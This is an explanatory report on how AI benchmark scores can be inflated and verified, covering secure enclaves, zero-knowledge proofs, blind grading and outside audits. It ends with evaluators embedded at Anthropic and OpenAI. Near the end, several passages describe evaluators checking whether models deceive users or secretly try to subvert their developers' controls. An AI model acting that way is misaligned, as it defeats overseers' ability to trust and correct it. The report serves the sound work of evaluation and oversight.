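Secrecy might also keep a benchmark useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer separate the best models. They selected 60 text benchmarks, mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, question format and whether its test data were public, and a second review checked every record.

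Their saturation index, S, compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the team calls high saturation. Larger tests were less saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, but the age trend wasn't statistically significant by itself. The team found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and advises benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

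This comparison included 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, so it could easily have missed a large difference between the two groups. If two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also used only one snapshot of each leaderboard, so it didn't directly measure how quickly each benchmark saturated.

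Akhtar and colleagues also calculate the index's standard error in an unusual way. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The test is treated as having 100 questions, which gives an index of 0.82, or high saturation. With the usual standard error, the index is practically zero. Under the usual formula, the benchmarks stay in largely the same order, but only 18% remain in the same one of the study's five saturation categories. The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated.

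Even a perfect saturation index wouldn't show whether scores are inflated. If five models all score 95% on a test, it is saturated whether they solved the questions or memorized the answers. Keeping a test secret may prevent memorization, but once the test is saturated, its owner still needs harder questions to tell the models apart.

### Separating the causes

Each cause of a gap between open and sealed scores calls for a different comparison.

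| Cause | Comparison that isolates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Similar models trained with and without planted copies | Schaeffer and colleagues: little change in scores up to 10 copies, near-maximum scores at about 100 |
| Tuning to repeated scores | Random parts of one test, with scores shown for only one part | Kaggle: usually small, about 1 point among top entries |
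| Practice on a known type of task | Models tested before and after identical practice | Not measured in these studies |
| Harder new items | People, or models that can't have seen either test, take both | GSM1k: new items about as hard, or slightly easier |
| Errors in answers or test programs | Experts recheck the same items | SWE-bench Verified: serious faults in 82 of 138 difficult tasks |

Practice on a known type of task is the hardest to classify. A developer could commission 50,000 new school maths problems in the style of GSM8k and train a model on them. No test question would leak, but the model's score would probably also rise on a sealed test of the same kind. Some of that gain would be real skill at school maths, but it might not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. A surprise task, like those in the Olympiad that Cruz and Aji propose, would help show whether it does.

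As with backtests, an auditor can use a clean control to estimate how much of the difference comes from harder questions. Here the control is a model that can't have seen either test. Suppose a company's model gets 85% on an open test and 75% on a new sealed one, while a model that predates the open test scores 7 points lower on the sealed test than on the open one. Harder questions then explain about 7 of the 10 points, and leaks and tuning may explain the other 3. Zhang and colleagues tried this check with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, but both were weak at maths, so their scores had little room to drop.

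### When rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the Kaggle study, argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its absolute scores are wrong. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. The ImageNet replication fits his view of rankings. The best model's 82.9% accuracy didn't hold up on new photographs, but the model still ranked third out of more than 60.

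A ranking is likely to hold if the error affects every model about equally, as the harder photographs did, but leaks often affect some models more than others. If model A would score 80% and model B 76% without a leak, a leak that adds 8 points to B's score alone puts B ahead, 84% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues found that many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse on GSM1k. Hardt's argument is therefore stronger for the ImageNet models, which mostly learned from the same training set, than for language models whose developers keep their training data secret.

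Even a correct ranking of models can't support a claim that one of them is 90% accurate. A hospital could use the ranking to choose between two cancer-detection models, but it would need a test on patients like its own to estimate how many cancers the better model would miss.

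## How can a secret test be run on a secret model?

If a developer offers its model for download, an evaluator can run a sealed test on their own computers without anyone else seeing the questions. With a proprietary model, either the evaluator or the company has to share its secret. Testing through the company's online interface sends every question to its servers in readable form. Testing on the evaluator's machines requires the company to hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that a rival or a thief could copy. Some evaluators get access to weights for other purposes, such as studying a model's internal activity. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

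Companies usually promise by contract not to log the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such arrangements have long kept outside test questions confidential. But nobody can show that a copy doesn't exist. An engineer's debugging file could carry the questions into a later training set without the company noticing. OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath left the same doubt. This also hurts honest companies, because they can't prove that they got a high score without training on the questions.

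### What a secure enclave proves

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspects that memory on its own machine finds only scrambled data.

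The signing key makes attestation possible, which is a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The resulting report carries those hashes and a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, a user makes three checks:

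1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
2. The report contains a random number that the user has just supplied, so it isn't a replay of an old one.
3. The hashes match those of the software the user agreed to.

The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The user encrypts the data with that key, so only this enclave can read it.

A hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Evaluators therefore want reproducible builds, where anyone can compile the published source code and get a file with the same hash. A single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the firmware on their chips, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

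The attested software must also have no way to leak data. If it allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the hashes. Enclave operating systems therefore run without a keyboard, screen or remote login, and their applications can send out little or no data.

### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had used an enclave to test a model while keeping the test hidden from the model's owner and the model hidden from the evaluators. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a research institute that used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Trask and colleagues describe the process in seven steps.

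1. The company prepares its model and the evaluator prepares the test, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other privilege.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model and fake questions, and write their code against those.
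5. Each party uploads its real code and files over an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

The sixth step is awkward because the code may be a trade secret. PySyft lets each party hide parts of its code that call only functions on an approved list. The approved functions do elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and can't send data anywhere. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, without learning how the model works.

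The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was small and fast and ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI took its questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions, which were meant to draw out dangerous answers on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff mark them. Singapore's institute ran a separate set of private questions about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

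Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot shows that two organisations can carry out the procedure, but not whether secrecy changed the result. The procedure also can't stop a developer from training on public practice prompts. AILuminate has 12,000 of these per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

The pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions, and replacing them with open ones was too much work for the project. AVERI accepted that it therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because each one takes a private signing key as an input. The parties also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

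These gaps are more serious because Google ran the cloud and had also developed the model, and AVERI wanted to hide the questions from the model's developer. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware still made it harder for Google to see the questions, but AVERI depended on Google for the machine, the unseen code, the operating system and the attestation service. Using another company's cloud would remove much of that dependence, if Google were willing to send its weights there.

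Trask and colleagues say that most of the burden was legal agreements and code review, and they hope to standardise the process until it takes almost no human effort. They put the enclave's computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. Larger models will need enclaves that span many chips, which they name as the next milestone.

The 2026 pilot still went well beyond a 2024 one, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried PySyft with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Neither side risked exposing confidential material in that earlier test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

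### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else, and it relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a company can use one to prove a benchmark score.

1. The company publishes a hash of its weights, which commits it to one model.
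2. Software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints that any correct run must satisfy.
3. The company runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer.
4. It publishes the proofs together, or combines them into one proof of the final score that keeps the individual answers private.

South and colleagues demonstrated this on small models, including language models built roughly like GPT-2. Their proofs hide the weights but reveal the general type of model.

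Checking a proof can be much faster than repeating the original calculation. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s illustrates this. Suppose someone claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The reader picks a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for the prime used in one recent system. Modern proofs extend this idea to entire models, and some also keep the matrices hidden.

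Working modulo a prime could let a cheat pass off one number as another. Modulo 7, for example, 12 and 5 are the same. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore proves that every quantity in the calculation stays small enough to prevent this.

Commercial models also use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the hardware or with how many requests the server handles at once. Most proof systems therefore cover a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, picked the same next token (word fragment) as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two common benchmarks. A company could reasonably prove a ten-point lead this way, but a one-point lead might come from the conversion.

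### What the proofs cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes for each answer. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, can prove the output of Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model handled so far. Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token.

| System | Largest model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
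|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per answer | 183 kB for a 7-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

FlashProve and Sable each need only one graphics chip. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with one letter, but not for a long chain of reasoning. Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random choices, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg intends them for open models.

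Sable and FlashProve are both slow compared with running the model alone. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what a fast server takes to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times.

Proving a model's answers is affordable for a benchmark. At Sable's published price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, proving 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64 and take about 26 hours on one chip. Doing the same for every customer's request would multiply a company's computing bill. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that requires less computation and reveals only the values along a path through the model. Verification takes the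 reader 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the check discloses some of the weights and examines only part of the calculation.

These proofs hide the model but not the test. The company has to read the questions to run the model on them, so a custodian should release them only after the company has published the hash of its weights. The test is then no longer secret, whereas an enclave would keep it secret so that the custodian could use it again. A proof also doesn't show whether the model had memorised the answers, or how many other models the company tried first.

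### A blind commit-and-reveal protocol

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers, and it may grade them differently if it is told which model wrote each answer. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose a way to show that the grading was blind.

1. The judge scores an anonymous answer, and its software publishes a hash of the score together with a secret random number.
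2. The model that wrote the answer reveals its identity. The judge's software then publishes the score and the random number, and a program on a blockchain checks them against the hash.

Because the hash is a commitment, the judge can't adjust the score once it learns the name.

In Pardasani and Singh's pilot, three models answered 58 questions and seven judges marked the answers twice, with and without the writer's name. One judge, GLM 5.1, gave 7 more points to a model called Sarvam M on questions about the international rivalry over computer chips when it was shown the writer's name. But the pilot included many such comparisons. Its two main tables list 36 pairs of judge and writer, 18 for factual questions and 18 for subjective ones. Three of the 36 have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that the weaker results need a larger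 study.

They demonstrated the protocol separately, on Anvil, a blockchain simulator that developers run on their own computers. Whoever runs Anvil can erase the record and start again, so the demonstration provides no trusted timestamp. On a public blockchain, outsiders could confirm that the score came before the name. A trusted timestamp on each of the two messages would show this more simply.

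A blockchain cannot show what happened before the first message. The operator could have told the judge the model's name, or run the judge ten times and committed to the most convenient score. The judge might also recognise a model by its writing style, as Pardasani and Singh admit. They suggest adding secure enclaves, which could at least show what software the judge was running. The protocol prevents the judge's score from being changed later, but it doesn't check which model wrote the answers or whether that model had seen the questions. Pardasani and Singh therefore seem too hopeful in expecting it to spare independent researchers much of the work of checking companies' benchmark claims.

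### Is the tested model the one that customers get?

A sound test may still mislead customers if the model they get is not the one tested, as with Meta's customised Llama 4. Even a provider that releases the model it tested, as Arena now requires, can change it later. Song lists changes that save money, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely or cutting the amount of reasoning.

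An enclave could hash the weights it loads and include the hash in its attestation. If customers' requests also ran in enclaves, customers could check for the same hash. Song objects that this makes the service depend on particular chips and on trust in their manufacturers.

An auditor who sees only the answers has to use statistics to detect a substitute model. Suppose the tested model answers "A" to a question 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 50% of the time. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 390 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the overall rate falls from 60% to 59%, and the auditor needs about 38,000 answers each from the tested model and the company's service. The auditor can't use the secret test for this, because asking its questions through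 the company's interface would reveal them.

Practical tests combine answers to many questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared whole answers from commercial services with answers from the original open models. With about ten answers per question, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. Of 31 services offering Llama models, 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's own weights. To run such a test on a closed model, an auditor first needs a trustworthy sample of answers from the tested version. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model by its output alone unreliable.

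South and colleagues suggest a more efficient approach, in which customers or auditors pick past answers at random and challenge the provider to prove that the committed model produced them. If a fraction f of the answers came from another model, k random challenges catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the answers come from a substitute model, 29 challenges give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them, while the simple statistical test needs tens of thousands of answers. This assumes that a substitute's answer always fails the challenge. But a cheaper model will sometimes give exactly the same answer as the better one.

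An honest provider could also fail if customers get the ordinary floating-point model but the proof covers a whole-number version, because the two will sometimes disagree. Song's design avoids this by checking the floating-point calculation itself, within a tolerance for rounding. It checks only randomly chosen points. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the error is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retries 2⁶⁴ times has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

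With 105 checks, a provider could still fake just under half of the calculation and pass. Lowering that threshold to a tenth takes 691 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation to produce the proof. So far, Song has produced such a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in 450 seconds and at a weaker security setting.

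## What does an outside auditor check, and how independent is the auditor?

An outside auditor can check where a company's test cases came from and whether its answer key was right, which cryptographic proofs can't show. To do this, the auditor needs access to the company's files and staff, so the conclusions they can draw depend on what the company hands over. How much readers should trust the auditor depends partly on who chose and paid them.

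### Auditing "92% accuracy on unseen cases"

Suppose an insurer wants to buy a model that sorts claims into those to pay at once and those a person should investigate. The seller advertises "92% accuracy on unseen cases", and the insurer hires an auditor.

The advertised statement is too vague to check, so the auditor first gets the seller to agree to an exact one. It might say that version 3.1 of the model gave the right label to 4,600 of 5,000 insurance claims filed in March 2026, and that nobody had used any of those claims to build it. The wording matters because a model that declined to label 400 of the 5,000 claims and got 4,232 of the rest right would be 92% accurate on the claims it labeled but only 85% accurate on all of them.

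Next, the auditor asks the seller for a list of every run on those 5,000 claims by any version of the model, including crashed and abandoned runs. The seller could leave some out, so the auditor compares the list with records kept for other purposes, such as the cloud provider's bills or the storage system's log of who opened the test file. If the log shows that the file was opened twelve times and the seller lists three runs, the auditor asks about the other nine. Runs on a private copy of the file would not appear in that log.

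The auditor hashes the test file, the scoring program and the model, and compares the hashes with any that the seller timestamped before the test. If the seller timestamped nothing, the auditor can confirm what the files contain now, but not what they contained earlier.

The auditor can recompute the score from the model's raw outputs, which should have one row per claim. This catches duplicated rows, dropped cases and miscounts. Large companies make such mistakes too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer.

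Someone could have edited the raw outputs, so the auditor also reruns the model on a random sample of the test cases. To raise the score from 90% to 92%, the seller would have to change 100 of the 5,000 outputs, and a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor has to pick the sample after receiving all the outputs, or the seller could avoid editing the sampled ones. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the auditor needs the original settings, or several reruns of each case, to know how many mismatches to expect.

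The auditor checks that the test cases were unseen by searching the training data for copies, near-copies and related cases. If four people claimed for the same car crash and three of those claims went into the training data, the model has already been trained on some of the information in the fourth.

The auditor must also confirm that customers get version 3.1, for example through a secure enclave's attestation.

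Finally, the report lists what the auditor didn't see. If the seller withheld its training data, for example, the auditor can confirm that a model was 92% accurate on the test cases, but not that those cases were not in the training data.

### Recomputing, rerunning and testing afresh

Recomputing and rerunning both use the seller's own test. The auditor can also collect new cases, for example 500 claims filed after the seller froze the model, and pay experts to label them.

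| Problem behind the 92% | Recomputing from saved outputs | Rerunning the same cases | Testing on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounted or dropped cases | Finds it | Finds it only if the auditor reruns everything | Gives a lower score |
| Edited outputs | Misses it | Finds it | Gives a lower score |
| Test cases in the training data | Misses it | Misses it | Gives a lower score |
| Best of many tries | Misses it | Misses it | Gives a lower score |
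| Mistakes in the answer key | Misses it | Misses it | Helps only if the new labels are better |

A test on new cases is the only one of these checks that can reveal inflation from contamination and selection, but it doesn't show which of them inflated the score. The score may also fall because the new claims are harder, like the new photographs for ImageNet. If the true accuracy is 92%, as the seller says, a test on 500 cases has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a score of 90% would be compatible with the seller's figure but 86% would not. New labels are expensive, so it makes sense to recompute the original score first. An auditor who finds 300 duplicated rows in an afternoon can ask the seller to correct the figure before paying anyone to label claims.

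### What investment auditors certify

Selective reporting has been a problem in fund management for decades. Suppose a manager runs five equally large accounts with the same strategy, and in one year they return 14%, 11%, 6%, 2% and −3%. The average return is 6%, but if the manager's brochure includes only the top two accounts, the average shown is 12.5%.

The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, publishes a voluntary code meant to prevent this, the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS). A firm that claims to comply must place every fee-paying, discretionary account in at least one composite, a group of accounts with a similar strategy. An account is discretionary if the client leaves the manager free enough to carry out the strategy. The firm reports the return of the whole composite, weighted by account size. When a client leaves, the account's past returns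 stay in the record. The firm also can't lengthen its record by joining backtested returns to real ones.

The firm must still judge which accounts are discretionary. A manager could be tempted to reclassify a losing account as non-discretionary on the grounds that the client had forbidden tobacco shares. GIPS therefore requires the firm to write down its definitions and apply them consistently.

A firm may hire an independent GIPS verifier to test whether it has designed suitable policies for building composites and for calculating and presenting returns, and whether it applies them across the firm. The verifier doesn't certify the returns themselves, so a "GIPS-verified" firm can still publish a wrong number. Firms that mention their verification must add this sentence: "Verification does not provide assurance on the accuracy of any specific performance report." A client who wants a particular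 composite checked has to look for a separate "performance examination".

A machine-learning company could adopt the composite rule, but it would need to list every variant and its score instead of reporting an average. The average describes what a fund's clients got because between them they own all five accounts. A model's customers get only the chosen version, so an average over 27 variants would be of little use to them. With the full list, they can judge how much of the chosen version's score is due to selection.

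### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

AI has no equivalent of GIPS yet, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) offers a detailed proposal. It defines frontier AI auditing as two jobs for an outside party: rigorously checking what leading developers say about safety and security, and judging whether their systems and practices meet the standards that apply. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so an audit that uses only the public product does not meet this definition.

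They want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. A company may have a well-controlled public chatbot but run an internal model with fewer safeguards, or protect its public interface well but its model weights badly. It may also change a filter or a system's instructions a week after the audit.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

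| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, some internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff from several departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
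| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, records and relevant staff | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, hardware tests, unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

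The levels are for safety claims, but they also show how much access an audit of the 92% figure needs. An AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the seller's own list of runs. Cherry-picked test results are first listed as detectable at AAL-2, where the auditor reads samples of the logs and repeats some of the company's tests. Even then, the auditor might miss a set of runs that the seller deliberately hid.

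### Cost, supply and who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Companies with billions in revenue can afford that, but a small firm selling an insurance model can't. Auditing a single accuracy figure is a much smaller job, though.

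A shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome than the cost. Audits require people who understand leading models, security and company governance, and many of them work for the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor subcontract to specialists. They also warn that expanding auditing too fast could reduce it to box-ticking. The pool of auditors is small enough that staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess OpenAI, contributed to the proposal. They have the relevant experience, but they also helped propose how their own profession should work.

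A long-standing objection to private auditing is that a company can replace an auditor who is too strict. The remedies proposed by Brundage and colleagues include disclosing all financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

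Refusing payment from AI companies removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access and free tokens (the units they charge for when someone uses a model). METR reported in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, so no AI company can threaten it with bankruptcy. But a company can still deny it further access, which would leave it with little to publish.

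### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started, and it says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports that it has no veto.

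On August 12, METR had begun a narrower assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment was therefore closer to recalculating existing results than to running new tests, and METR might not have noticed if someone at Anthropic had recorded a benchmark score wrongly.

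Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. In the main analysis, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval understates METR's uncertainty.

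Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it could also be used to withhold embarrassing evidence, and only METR and Anthropic know what was redacted.

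METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but readers without the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

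METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, though METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the February report, finding that its evidence, including a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, didn't adequately support the conclusion that risk was very low. METR still accepted that conclusion because of later evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report in response, and METR published reviews of both the original and the planned revision so readers could see what had changed.

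A month before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

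The argument about authority is right, because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR has an agreement with its host. The argument about social ties is weaker than it was in September, because METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold. But METR and Anthropic agreed each time that the risk was low. A harder test of METR's independence will come when it concludes that a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic wants to release it.

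### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each organisation has a limited task.

The terms are clearest for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, which will examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

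| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like since October. In the earlier assessment, Anthropic could decline individual requests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
| Veto | None over publication | None over the report as a whole, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |
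| Delay | METR published a week after the assessment ended | OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for a delay |
| Payment | None, but Anthropic supplies tokens | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table, because it withholds an entire finding instead of redacting some of the evidence for it. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users and a released one doesn't, the public will read only about the released one. The full report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there.

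Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. It has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo had earlier argued, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that assessors should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The pilot takes this approach to four such claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use.

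*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The attestation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's careless remark, but makes it difficult for Apollo to report a warning given only in conversation.

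Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks the work of Goodfire, which analyses models' internal activity, looks like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some findings but will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. This may well make the models safer, but a report written mainly for the developer's staff is a poor substitute for a third-party audit.

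### What the law requires

Illinois has the first US state law that requires independent audits of leading AI developers. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. Large developers must be audited every year from 2028.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act, which starts on January 1, 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours.

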